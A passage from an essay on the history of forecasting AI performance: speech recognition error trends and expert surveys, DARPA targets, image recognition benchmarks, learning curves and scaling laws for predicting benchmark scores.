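The boldest extrapolation came from the computational linguist Kenneth Church. In a talk published as *Speech and Language Processing*, Church (2004) compared progress in speech with Moore's law and stated that recognition error was falling tenfold per decade. Each year's error is then the previous year's multiplied by

10^(−1/10) ≈ 0.794

which is a fall of about 21 percent a year, or a halving every three years. An error of 40 percent would become 20 percent after three years and 4 percent after ten.

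Church's rate fits some of the tests far better than others:

| Test | First error | Last error | Fall per year | Last error at Church's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio and television news, 1995–1998 | 27% | 13.5% | 21% | 13.5% |
| EARS telephone conversations, 2002–2004 | 27.8% | 13.5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Meetings with head microphones, 2004–2007 | 32.7% | 25.7% | 8% | 16.4% |
| NIST's telephone test of 2000, tried again in 2016 | 25.4% | 8.4% | 7% | 0.6% |

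The first two rows show why the claim was reasonable in 2004. The news results match it exactly, although the 1995 and 1998 recordings came from different programmes, and the EARS results beat it. But both rows cover short periods when sponsors had just begun to fund and focus on a new task. The last row is a better test of a claim about decades, because it covers sixteen years and the recordings stayed the same. Those recordings are in two parts of about equal size, and the 8.4 percent is the average of a Microsoft system's error rates on them, 5.8 and 11.0 percent. Error fell threefold over the sixteen years, but at Church's rate it would have fallen fortyfold.

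No system could have reached 0.6 percent anyway. Professional transcribers made 5.9 percent errors on one part of that test and 11.3 percent on the other, so below about 8 or 9 percent, a falling score partly measures agreement with the person who wrote the official transcript. Woodland had already discussed this limit in slides for EARS, and the laboratories proposed to score only the words on which two independent transcribers agreed. At Church's rate, machines would have matched the transcribers' average on the 2000 test in late 2004, about twelve years before they did.

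Church also expected researchers to alternate between learning from data and relying on theories of language, in a cycle of about forty years. He predicted that theory would return in the 2010s, but deep learning took over in that decade, and it relies on data even more heavily than the statistical methods it replaced.

### A scale with people on it

Speech recognition lacked a scale like the Elo rating that could compare an old machine, a new machine and a person even if they had never taken the same test. Roger Moore, a British speech researcher unrelated to Moore's law, had proposed one in the 1970s, the "human equivalent noise ratio". His university profile, *Professor Roger Moore*, describes it as a measure that doesn't depend on the vocabulary.

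To find the ratio, testers measure how often a recogniser gets words wrong. They then play the same words to people and add noise until the people make just as many mistakes. The ratio is the strength of the speech relative to the noise at that point, in decibels. At 0 decibels the two are equally strong, and at 10 decibels the speech is ten times as powerful. A harder vocabulary causes more mistakes in people too, so the ratio should stay about the same even if the recogniser's word error rate jumps.

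This makes extrapolation easier, because a forecaster can put a digit recogniser from 1980 and a dictation program from 1997 on one chart and extend a line through them to estimate when machines will recognise speech as well as people do in an ordinary room. Moore writes in *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology* that he has used his model this way to project recognisers' performance. In *Towards speech recogniser assessment using a human reference standard*, Cox, Linford and colleagues (1998) proposed a similar measure because they thought word error rates gave very limited information about performance.

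The drawback of the noise ratio is that every new set of recordings needs a new group of listeners, or a model of human hearing that everybody trusts, whereas a computer can calculate a word error rate in minutes. NIST kept reporting word error rates. The noise ratio would also stop being useful once machines beat people without added noise, since adding noise can't make people hear better. Elo ratings have no such limit, so they could still measure chess programs long after Deep Blue.

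### How recognisers compare with listeners now

Lippmann (1997) compared people and machines on six collections of speech and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people, even when someone read clearly in a quiet room. The gap was wider for noisy or spontaneous speech.

Deep learning closed most of this gap within a few years. On Switchboard, Saon and colleagues report that error fell from 14 percent to 8.0, then 6.6 and then 5.8. The last figure comes from Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), which found its system slightly ahead of professional transcribers on both parts of NIST's test from 2000. The result was narrow, because most of the Switchboard speakers also appear in the training recordings and researchers had been tuning systems on this test for sixteen years. A second study, which used several transcribers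 and a more careful process, measured human error at 5.1 percent, so Microsoft had to improve its system again before it could announce in 2017 that it had matched people.

Later comparisons tested people and recognisers in noise, much as Moore had suggested. In a 2024 study, described in the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff played sentences with static or pub noise to native British English listeners and several recognisers. Some of the speakers wore face masks. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it equalled them. The older recognisers did worse than people. Whisper's mistakes were also harder to notice, because it tended to fill gaps with fluent but wrong sentences. It had trained on more than 500 years of speech. Moore (2003) had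 tried to estimate how much data recognisers would need in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* is a little less favourable to machines, rating modern recognisers between normal and mildly impaired.

The best systems now make so few errors on clear English speech that further improvement is hard to measure. The tracking site Codesota, in *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), puts their error rate at 1.5 to 2 percent on a standard test of audiobook recordings, close to the error rate of the official transcripts. Other languages and everyday conditions remain harder. IBM, whose automatic order-taking system McDonald's tried at its drive-throughs, still didn't consider the problem fully solved in 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Why IBM says speech recognition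 is not a fully solved problem* (2025). Tech Brew's journalists use a transcription program that repeatedly inserts "Covid" when nobody has said it.

### Moore's five surveys

Roger Moore also ran the longest series of expert forecasts in the field. Every six years from 1997 to 2021, he gave people at a leading speech recognition workshop a list of statements and asked for the year in which each would come true, or "never". He repeated the original twelve statements each time, so his surveys, unlike those about human-level AI, can be used to check whether expectations changed. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) collects all five rounds.

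| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Number of statements | 12 | 20 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| **Median date for each statement** | | | | | |
| Most new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| People normally book flights by talking to a machine on the phone | 2007 | 2010 | 2022 | 2032 | 2030 |
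| Recognition is as accurate as an average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A caller can talk to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Telephones translate between callers | – | 2030 | 2040 | 2035 | 2034 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned hidden Markov models | – | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |
| There is no more need for speech research | Never | Never | Never | Never | 2100 |
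| **First twelve statements together** | | | | | |
| Median date | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Share of answers that were "never" | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |

In the first three rounds of the survey, the predicted dates receded faster than time passed. In 1997 respondents expected the typical event in 13 years, in 2003 they expected it in 17, and in 2009 in 19. Moore (2011) concluded in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* that the predicted events were generally no nearer than before. One respondent in 1997 had answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for the next 25. By 2021 the trend had reversed, with the typical event expected in nine years and hardly anyone answering "never". The last round had only 21 respondents, though, so its medians are uncertain.

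Moore (2005), in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, explains that the 1997 participants agreed not to publish their answers because the answers might put off funding agencies. Medians summarize the answers better than averages here. The average he gives for 1997 is 2056, compared with a median of 2010, because a few people wrote years such as 3001 and 5001.

The early dates for products were mostly too early. Voice recognition became common at home with smart speakers, which Amazon began selling in late 2014, so the 1997 median of 2007 was off by roughly a decade and the 2009 median of 2020 was about right. Booking flights by voice never became normal, partly because of the technology and partly because travellers had moved to websites. The share of respondents answering "never" rose from 5 percent in 1997 to 41 percent in 2015. Microsoft included dictation in Windows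 Vista, which went on sale in 2007, so by 2009 most new PCs arguably had it, yet that year's respondents gave a median of 2015. They may have been thinking of dictation that people would actually use.

Forecasts of accuracy erred in the opposite direction. If Microsoft's 2016 result on telephone conversations counts as matching an average transcriber, the 1997 median of 2020 was four years too late, and the 2009 median of 2035 was nineteen years too late. In 2015, when deep learning was well established, the median was still 2030. Respondents could defend that date by saying that the statement covers all kinds of speech, including speech in noisy rooms and with strong accents. Because the statement named no test, we can't tell whether they misjudged the technology or had a harder standard in mind.

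They were also slow to expect a change of method. Since the 1980s, nearly all recognisers had been based on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. In 2003, 41 percent of respondents thought that most systems would never abandon these models, and the median date for doing so was 2040. By the early 2020s the leading recognisers, including Whisper, were single neural networks that converted sound to text without a hidden Markov model. Knowing the current method well seems to have made it harder to imagine its replacement. But Moore found in 2009 that veterans were neither more nor less optimistic than newcomers.

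Moore had taken several of the statements added in 2003 from Kurzweil's books, so Kurzweil's forecasts can be compared directly with the researchers'. Kurzweil expected translating telephones in the 2000s, and the researchers said 2030. They arrived between those dates. Microsoft opened its Skype translation service to a first group of users at the end of 2014, and Samsung built live translation of phone calls into a handset in 2024. Kurzweil did worse on dictation. He expected that people would dictate most text by 2009, but they still type most of it. In an earlier paper of the same title, Moore and Marxer (2016) quote a respondent who pointed out that accuracy wasn't the only obstacle, because many people find it hard to speak in well-formed sentences.

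### Bernsen's timeline of products

For a European workshop in November 2000, the Danish researcher Niels Ole Bernsen drafted *Speech-Related Technologies*, which lists several dozen technologies with the year in which each would first be ready (Bernsen, 2000). He joked that this part of the paper "excels in guesswork", but he defined the years carefully. Each was the earliest opportunity to sell the technology in at least one major language, perhaps at a high price and to few customers.

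| Technology | Bernsen's date |
|---|---|
| Continuous speech recognition in the operating systems of workstations | 2002 |
| Continuous speech recognition in mobile devices, with 10,000 words | 2003 |
| Useful portable translators for spoken sentences | 2003 |
| Satisfactory spoken car navigation | 2004 |
| Useful transcription of meetings with several speakers | 2006 |
| Useful summaries of meetings | 2008 |
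| Usable speech and text translation for all non-critical situations, with a medium vocabulary | 2010 |

He placed conversation and translation with an unlimited vocabulary "beyond 2010", among the dreams.

Meeting transcription is the easiest entry to check, because NIST was testing it at the time. In 2007, a year after Bernsen's date, the best system still got about 40 percent of the words wrong with table microphones and a quarter wrong with head-worn ones. Few people would call the table-microphone transcripts useful, although they might be good enough for finding where a topic was mentioned. Useful meeting summaries became ordinary office software only in the 2020s, about fifteen years later than Bernsen forecast. Bernsen was closer on simple recognition for computers, which Microsoft included in a version of Windows for tablets in 2002.

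Readers have to decide for themselves what counts as "useful", "usable" or "satisfactory". If Bernsen had written "15 percent word error on meetings by 2006", anyone could have seen from the 2004 results that the forecast was at risk of failing. Even so, his list was more specific than most. In 2010 the journalist Matt Thompson predicted that transcription would become "fast, free, and decent" at some point in the near future, as Scientific American recalls in *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?* He gave no date, but the forecast arguably came true in 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper for free.

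### DARPA's targets

The most precise numbers published for future speech and translation systems were targets, not forecasts. A sponsor sets a target to tell researchers what they must achieve to keep their funding, and may deliberately ask for more than anyone expects. A missed target therefore doesn't show that its author was a bad forecaster.

DARPA's Strategic Computing plan of 1983, which Robert Kahn and Lynn Conway did much to write, set goals for a ten-year programme in machine intelligence. For speech, the goal was a system that by the early 1990s would understand about 10,000 words from any speaker, in natural sentences and with moderate background noise. Researchers reached the vocabulary target, the easiest part of the goal to measure, roughly on time. NIST was testing recognisers with 20,000-word vocabularies by the mid-1990s, but those tests used people reading newspaper articles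 aloud. Lippmann's comparison shows that recognisers of the time coped badly with noise and spontaneous speech, which the goal also covered.

In EARS, DARPA replaced such descriptions with word error rates. Woodland lists the yearly targets for telephone conversations, which also required ever faster systems:

| Year | Target | Computing time allowed per hour of speech | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
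| 2002 | Starting point | Unlimited | 27.8% |
| 2003 | 22.2% | Unlimited | 17.4% |
| 2004 | 15.6% | 20 hours | 13.5% |
| 2005 | 10.0% | 10 hours | – |
| 2007 | 5.6% | 1 hour | – |

The plan required error to fall by 27 percent a year on average, even faster than Church's rate, and DARPA would decide whether to continue the programme based on the results. The laboratories comfortably beat the first two targets. But Woodland, who led the Cambridge team, called the later ones "extremely challenging", which suggests that he would have forecast higher error rates if asked. DARPA ended EARS before the later targets could be tested. Machines reached error rates near 5.6 percent on a different set of telephone conversations around 2016, nine years after the target date.

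The successor programme, GALE, began in 2005 and combined speech recognition with translation from Arabic and Chinese into English. DARPA's programme manager, Joseph Olive, measured accuracy by the number of changes a human editor had to make to give a translation the right meaning. If the editor changed 25 words in a hundred, the accuracy was 75 percent. The first year's targets were 75 percent for text and 65 percent for speech, and the final targets, set for about five years later, were 95 and 90 percent. The teams met the first year's targets. By the end of the programme, they had come much closer to the final targets in Arabic news than in Chinese, where they remained well short of 95 percent.

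Apart from these targets, hardly anyone seems to have forecast translation scores, although NIST had tested translation programs since 2001. Its main measure was BLEU, which compares a machine's output with human translations and counts how many short sequences of words they share. A score of 1 means complete overlap. In 2005 Google's system won the Arabic test with 0.51 and the Chinese test with 0.35. In 2006 its winning Arabic score fell to 0.43 because NIST had added broadcasts and internet discussions to the news articles used the year before, and informal language is harder to translate. Extrapolating from the two Arabic scores would have wrongly suggested that machine translation was getting worse. Such changes to the tests were one reason forecasts were scarce.

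### Image recognition before and after 2012

Computer vision had a steadier test in the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, which a group of researchers in Europe ran every year from 2005 to 2012. From 2007 on, the challenge used the same twenty kinds of object, including bicycles, cats and sofas. In the detection task, a program had to draw a box around each of these objects in a photograph, and a box counted if it overlapped the correct one by at least half. Programs were scored by mean average precision, which is higher when a program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. A perfect score is 100 percent.

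| Year | Best detection score |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 17% |
| 2008 | 23% |
| 2009 | 28% |
| 2010 | 37% |
| 2011 | 41% |
| 2012 | 41% |

The photographs changed somewhat from year to year, so small differences in score mean little. Still, the series covered six years with a fixed list of objects and a clear scoring rule, and the organisers don't seem to have used it to predict the next winner's score. In 2012, a forecaster who looked at the last two results would have expected the methods of the time, which combined hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes, to stay near 41 percent. Another who extended the average gain from 2007 to 2011, six points a year, would have predicted 53 percent for 2013.

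In late 2013 Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley reached 53 percent with a deep neural network. They first trained it on more than a million labelled photographs from another collection, ImageNet, then adapted it to the twenty PASCAL objects. By 2015 similar systems scored above 70 percent. The straight line matched the 2013 score, but probably by luck, since nothing in the earlier scores showed that a new method was about to restart progress. A forecaster who studied only the old methods would have had good reason to expect the plateau to continue.

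In April 2011 Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student researching vision, published an estimate in a blog post about CIFAR-10, a test in which programs sort colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes such as ship, frog and truck. The best programs were right about 80 percent of the time. Karpathy labelled some of the pictures himself and scored 94 percent. Because there were too few training pictures to cover the variety within each class, he thought it would be hard for programs to go much above 80 percent, though 85 to 90 might be possible. He gave no date, so this was a guess about a ceiling rather than a full performance forecast.

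Neural networks passed 90 percent accuracy within about two years and 95 percent by 2015, when Karpathy added a note to the post saying his prediction had been way off. By 2020 the best exceeded 99 percent. The error rate fell from 20 percent to 10, then 5, then less than 1, halving roughly every two years, which was faster than even Church had claimed for speech. Karpathy had looked closely at the pictures and had a sensible reason for his ceiling, but he had in mind networks limited to the 50,000 training pictures, and those that reached 99 percent had first learned from millions of other images.

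## Could performance be predicted from the amount of training data?

Karpathy's ceiling for CIFAR-10 was a guess about how much a program could learn from 50,000 pictures. Researchers had a more systematic way to answer such questions, the *learning curve*, which relates a system's error to the amount of data it has learned from. Its usual form is

error = *a* + *b* × *n*^(−*c*)

where *n* is the number of training examples. The floor *a* is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, for instance because some examples are ambiguous or the method is too simple for the task. The other two numbers describe the excess above the floor. Its size depends on *b*, and *c* sets how fast it shrinks. If *c* is 0.5, a hundred times more data cuts the excess to a tenth. If *c* is 0.1, the same increase removes only 37 percent of it.

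Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, gets 20 percent of a test wrong after training on 1,000 examples and 12 percent wrong after 10,000. If more data can never bring the error below 5 percent, the excess over that floor has fallen from 15 points to 7. Another tenfold increase in data should shrink the excess by the same ratio, to 7 × 7/15 = 3.3 points, so the predicted error at 100,000 examples is 8.3 percent. But two measurements aren't enough to determine the floor, because other values fit them just as well.

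| Floor *a* | Exponent *c* | Error at 3,160 examples | Error at 100,000 examples | Examples needed for 6% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 230,000 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 15.2% | 8.3% | 3.6 million |
| 8% | 0.48 | 14.9% | 9.3% | No number is enough |

At ten times the data, the predictions differ by only about two percentage points. But someone who needs an error of 6 percent might have to collect 23 or 360 times as much data, or might never reach it. A third measurement at 3,160 examples would help only if it were precise enough to distinguish an error of 15.5 percent from one of 14.9 percent. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the result by about one point.

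### Predicting three weeks of training

In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories found a way to estimate the error floor from small training sets. They had 60,000 handwritten digits and too little computing power to train every promising classifier on all of them. Choosing the classifier that did best on a small sample was risky, because one that leads at 10,000 examples can fall behind at 15,000.

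They solved this by also measuring the error on the training examples. A classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on examples it has already seen. As the training set grows, its error on new examples falls, its error on the training examples rises, and both approach the floor. If they approach it at the same rate, the floor is halfway between them. In the example above, a classifier with 12 percent error on new examples and 4 percent on its training examples would have a floor of 8 percent. Plotting the difference between the two errors against the size of the training set, on logarithmic scales, gives a straight line whose slope gives the exponent.

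The team first tried this on a simple classifier that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9. From measurements with up to 2,560 examples, they made excellent predictions of its performance with much larger training sets. They then applied the method to LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits, and a new version with more feature maps, the parts of the network that detect patterns. After both had trained on 12,000 digits, it was clear that the new version would outperform the old one, but the team wanted to know whether the improvement would justify three weeks of training on the full set. From three smaller runs, they predicted that the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one. The result of the full training agreed well with the prediction.

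This was a successful forecast of a score on a stated measure, but it didn't need a calendar date. Cortes and colleagues also noticed that harder tasks had a higher floor and a smaller exponent, which no theory of the time explained. A forecaster therefore couldn't use the exponent from an easy task for a hard one.

### A billion words

Banko and Brill, two Microsoft researchers, wanted to improve a grammar checker and had to decide whether to work on better algorithms or use more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they tested this on words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". The program is given a sentence with the word removed and has to choose the right one. Training data for this task is easy to get, because any well-edited text already contains the correct answers.

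In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained four kinds of program to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". They collected a billion words from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task before. They trained the programs on growing portions of this collection and tested them on a separate million words from the Wall Street Journal. Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training words, all the way to a billion.

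The improvement varied a lot between word pairs. When the training text grew from a million words to a billion, the error rate fell about threefold for "then" and "than", from 3.8 percent to 1.2 percent, but less than twofold for "among" and "between", from 18.2 percent to 9.8 percent. The text also needed correct labels. When the researchers let the programs label new text themselves, accuracy improved for a while and then declined.

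Their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, shows how easily a forecaster could have missed this. On an ordinary scale, a curve drawn from the first million words seemed to level off. Yet the worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. A very simple program that only remembered neighbouring words also fell from among the best at a million words to the worst at a billion.

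Banko and Brill also examined the mistakes that one program still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent of these cases, an informative word was present but had never appeared in the training text, so more text might help. In 42 percent, the information the program took from the sentence wasn't enough to decide, and in the remaining 1 percent the newspaper itself had used the wrong word. So about 43 percent of the remaining error would survive any amount of text, unless somebody changed the program. This gives a rough estimate of the error floor without fitting a curve.

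*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) used far more data, up to two trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks). Its language model counted short sequences of words, 300 billion of them in the largest version, and helped the translation program choose fluent English. Each doubling of news text added about 0.5 points to the BLEU score (on a scale of 0 to 100), compared with only about 0.15 for general web text.

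At those rates, a thousand times more news text would add 5 points, and a thousand times more web text would add 1.5. Raising Google's winning score in the 2005 Chinese test from 35 to 45 would take twenty doublings of news text, or a million times as much. Steady gains per doubling can therefore sound more impressive than they are. The gains also can't continue forever, because the scale ends at 100, and the measured range doesn't show where they will slow down.

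### How many lifetimes of speech?

Most of this work was about how much a system would improve with more data. In 2003, Moore instead asked how much data a speech recogniser would need to match a human listener. He used results from Lori Lamel and colleagues, who had trained recognisers for news broadcasts on between ten minutes and 140 hours of speech. In one series, which used machine-generated training transcripts, the word error rate fell from 26.4 percent with 8 hours of speech to 21.0 percent with 140 hours.

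The results looked like straight lines when plotted against the logarithm of the hours, so Moore extended them. In that series, the error fell 5.4 points as the data increased 17.5-fold, or 4.3 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, removing the remaining 21 points would take another 4.8 tenfold increases, to almost 10 million hours. Moore estimated that an error close to zero would take 3 million to 10 million hours based on Lamel's earlier experiments, and 600,000 to 800,000 hours based on the later ones.

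Moore then estimated how much speech a person hears. One study had found that adults speak to a young baby for about 20 minutes a day, or 120 hours in the first year. An American study of 42 families implied about 800 hours a year for a child of two or three. For adults, he assumed two hours a day of listening in conversation and 3.7 hours of radio or television, or about 2,000 hours a year. The total comes to roughly 1,000 hours by age two, 10,000 by ten and 150,000 by eighty. These are rough figures, and children in the American study heard from 600 to 2,100 words an hour, depending on their parents' social class.

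By this count, a recogniser would need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech. It would still get 10 to 20 percent of the words wrong after training on 10,000 hours, which is enough for a ten-year-old. An earlier version of the argument, Moore's *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), put the requirement at up to 100 lifetimes.

The straight line was a questionable choice because the improvement slowed as training data grew. In Lamel's series with human transcripts, error fell by 8.3 points per tenfold increase in data between 1 and 33 hours, but by only 4.7 points per tenfold increase between 33 and 123 hours. The table compares a straight line that falls at the later rate with a learning curve that passes through the results for 1 and 123 hours and has a floor of zero error.

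| Hours of speech | Measured error | Straight line | Learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 27.9% | 33.3% |
| 33 | 20.7% | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| 67 | 19.1% | 19.2% | 19.5% |
| 123 | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| 800,000 | – | 0% | 5.9% |

The line and the curve both fit the three larger training sets to within about half a point, but they give very different estimates of the data needed for human-level performance. Lippmann had found that machines often made ten times as many errors as people, so suppose the target is an error rate of 1.8 percent. The line reaches it at about 330,000 hours, or two lifetimes. The curve reaches it at about 8 billion hours, or more than 50,000 lifetimes, and would never reach it with any floor above 1.8 percent. Moore's totals, though enormous, may still have been far too low for the methods he was extrapolating.

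Moore deliberately assumed that recognisers would go on learning from speech as inefficiently as they did in 2003. He therefore concluded that simply demanding more data was the wrong strategy, and that researchers needed a method that would change the slope. He also pointed out that a child learns under quite different conditions, hearing speech together with everything else that is going on.

Microsoft's 2016 system, which matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations, learned from roughly 2,000 hours of recorded speech, about what Moore thought an adult hears in a year. That supports his view that better methods could greatly reduce the data needed, although the system also learned from a large amount of text. Whisper large-v3 learned from 500 years of speech, which is about thirty lifetimes by Moore's measure and well inside his range of 4 to 70. But its success doesn't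 confirm his lines, because Whisper is a different kind of system, the speech was in many languages, and an earlier version of Whisper produced most of the transcripts.

### Why the curves did not become dated forecasts

Forecasting performance in a given year from a learning curve also requires a prediction of how much data researchers will have by then. Moore's article does not include such a prediction. Starting from 123 hours in 2002, a line like his reaches zero error in about 2021 if training sets grow tenfold every five years, and in about 2040 if they grow tenfold every ten years. The first Whisper model, released in 2022, used 680,000 hours, so the largest training sets had grown tenfold roughly every five years.

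This growth would have been hard to predict from past practice. Banko and Brill looked at papers from a yearly workshop on very large text collections and found that the average training set had hardly grown between 1995 and 2000. By some estimates, the web already held more than 500 billion words. A forecaster who extended the trend in training set size would have expected almost no progress from data, even though the growth of the web suggested a great deal.

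A dated forecast of performance would have depended on the cost of labeled data. Banko and Brill estimated the cost of labeling every word in a billion-word collection with its part of speech. If a person checked each label, this would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. If software could find exactly the labels that were wrong, the cost would fall to $2 million, and if each correction also fixed nine similar errors, it would fall to $200,000. A forecaster would have had to predict which of these tools somebody would build and whether anyone would pay for the labeling.

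The curves also held the method fixed, which was sensible for planning the next month's work but not for forecasting ten years ahead. Each curve covered only one task. The curve for "then" and "than" would have given the wrong rate even for "among" and "between", and neither curve could have predicted performance at translation. Forecasting AI performance broadly would have required measuring hundreds of tasks, and for most of them people would have had to label the data by hand.

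For the people who drew the curves, "ten times more data" was a more useful condition than "by 2010", because they could decide to collect the data but had no control over the year. Cortes and colleagues wanted to know whether to spend three weeks of computing time. Banko and Brill wanted to know whether to collect text or write algorithms, and Moore was arguing about which research to pursue.

### From learning curves to scaling laws

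In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured learning curves for deep networks in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power of the amount of training data, though at different rates. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model's loss also falls predictably with larger networks and more training compute. *Loss* measures how badly the model predicts the next token in a text, and is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. People call these relations *scaling laws*.

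The most widely used formula has a form that Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2020 and that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made popular in 2022:

loss = *a* + *b*/*p*^*c* + *g*/*d*^*h*

Here *p* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and *d* is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers fit the constants *b*, *c*, *g* and *h* to measurements. If the network is so large that the middle term is close to zero, the formula is nearly the same as the learning curve that Cortes and colleagues used. Training compute is roughly 6 × *p* × *d*, so the formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more text.

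Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams disagreed about that division. Kaplan's team concluded that networks should grow much faster than the training text, and Hoffmann's that both should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, early language models had too little training text for their size. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters to count and how carefully each team had adjusted its training settings.

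Those settings can hide a scaling law. Lourie and Cho's team trained small networks of 4 million to 34 million parameters, trying different combinations of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. With 4 or 16 combinations for each size, they saw no usable law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss of a network about eight times larger than any used in the fit.

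Longer extrapolations had the same problem as the invented classifier. When the team repeated the fit with different samples of training runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different floors. Differences in the floor could even change which design seemed better. The team compared two ways of arranging a network's layers, and one was ahead at every size they tested. The other appeared to overtake it eventually if each design had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

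With enough data, predictions of loss can be very good. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small training runs of a network on particle physics data, then used it to predict the loss of five larger runs, which used up to 113 times more compute than any run in the fit. The largest error was 0.66 percent. However, physicists and people who use language models don't want a low loss for its own sake.

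### Do scaling laws predict scores on tasks?

Predicting a benchmark score is harder, because a model can get better at predicting text without answering more questions correctly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On others, scores stayed flat and then jumped, got worse as loss fell, moved up and down, or showed no trend.

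The pattern could also depend on how researchers set up the experiment. On a test of everyday knowledge called CommonsenseQA, one team's scores rose and fell as models improved, while another team's followed a clean curve. The teams trained different networks and offered different numbers of answer choices. A forecaster who relied on a published curve could therefore be wrong even about whether scores would rise or fall.

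At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more optimistic. They skipped loss and related the score directly to training compute, using

−log(*Q*) = *A*/*C*^*α*

where *Q* is the share of correct answers, *C* is compute, and *A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark. If a model answers half the questions correctly and *α* is 0.2, ten times more compute should bring it to about 65 percent. For multiple-choice tests, they first corrected the score for lucky guesses.

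They tested the formula on twelve benchmarks by predicting the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. This result is useful for a company planning its next model, but the conditions were favourable. All the models had the same ratio of training text to parameters, and the fit left out results less than five points above guessing. The basic formula also implies that enough compute would produce a perfect score, even on a benchmark with errors in its answer key. Krajewski and colleagues offer a version that allows for such errors.

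Leaving out scores near guessing avoids the hardest case, a test so difficult that every small model scores zero and there is no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this case by giving the small models hints so that they solve some of the problems. It fits one formula relating scores to compute and the amount of help, then uses it to predict how larger models will do without hints.

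Others replace the simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict how scores will develop, without assuming that they follow a particular kind of curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) looks for measurements that change more smoothly than accuracy. In one test, the researchers used the first 80,000 steps of training to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps, which takes about 18 times as much compute. Such methods make better use of early results, but they still assume that the rest of the training will follow a pattern that can be found in those results.

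Moore's warning about fixed methods applies here too, and it can now be tested with recent data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of language models on six benchmarks. For each amount of compute used in the initial training, they estimated the score that only the best 2 percent of models exceeded. These models had also received further training, for example to follow instructions, so the estimates reflect the best methods in use at the time. They then checked whether newer models stayed within the limits estimated from older ones.

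On four of the six benchmarks, which tested knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the limits held, with between 96 and 100 percent of the newer models scoring below them. But each check tested forecasts only about three months ahead, so this is weak evidence that a forecast would hold for several years. On difficult mathematics problems, the limit kept rising as developers found better ways to train models of the same size. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute the next models would use would still have underestimated their mathematics scores.

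## How far does hardware predict what AI can do?

To turn a hardware forecast into a performance forecast, one has to know how much performance each increase in computing power buys, and how fast better methods will change that amount. For a game with ratings, the relation is

points gained per year = (points per doubling of compute × doublings per year) + points from better methods

Moravec and the other hardware forecasters had a good estimate only of how often computing power doubled. They substituted an estimate of the brain's computing power for the other quantities they needed. In chess and Go, programmers could measure how many rating points a program gained per doubling by playing it against a slower copy of itself.

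### What a doubling was worth

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, ran such matches in the 1970s with his chess machine Belle, using versions that differed only in speed. According to Grace, each extra level of search (one more half-move of looking ahead) added about 200 rating points between 1400 and 2000. An extra level takes about six times the speed, or 2.58 doublings, so the gain was

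200 / log₂(6) ≈ 77 points per doubling

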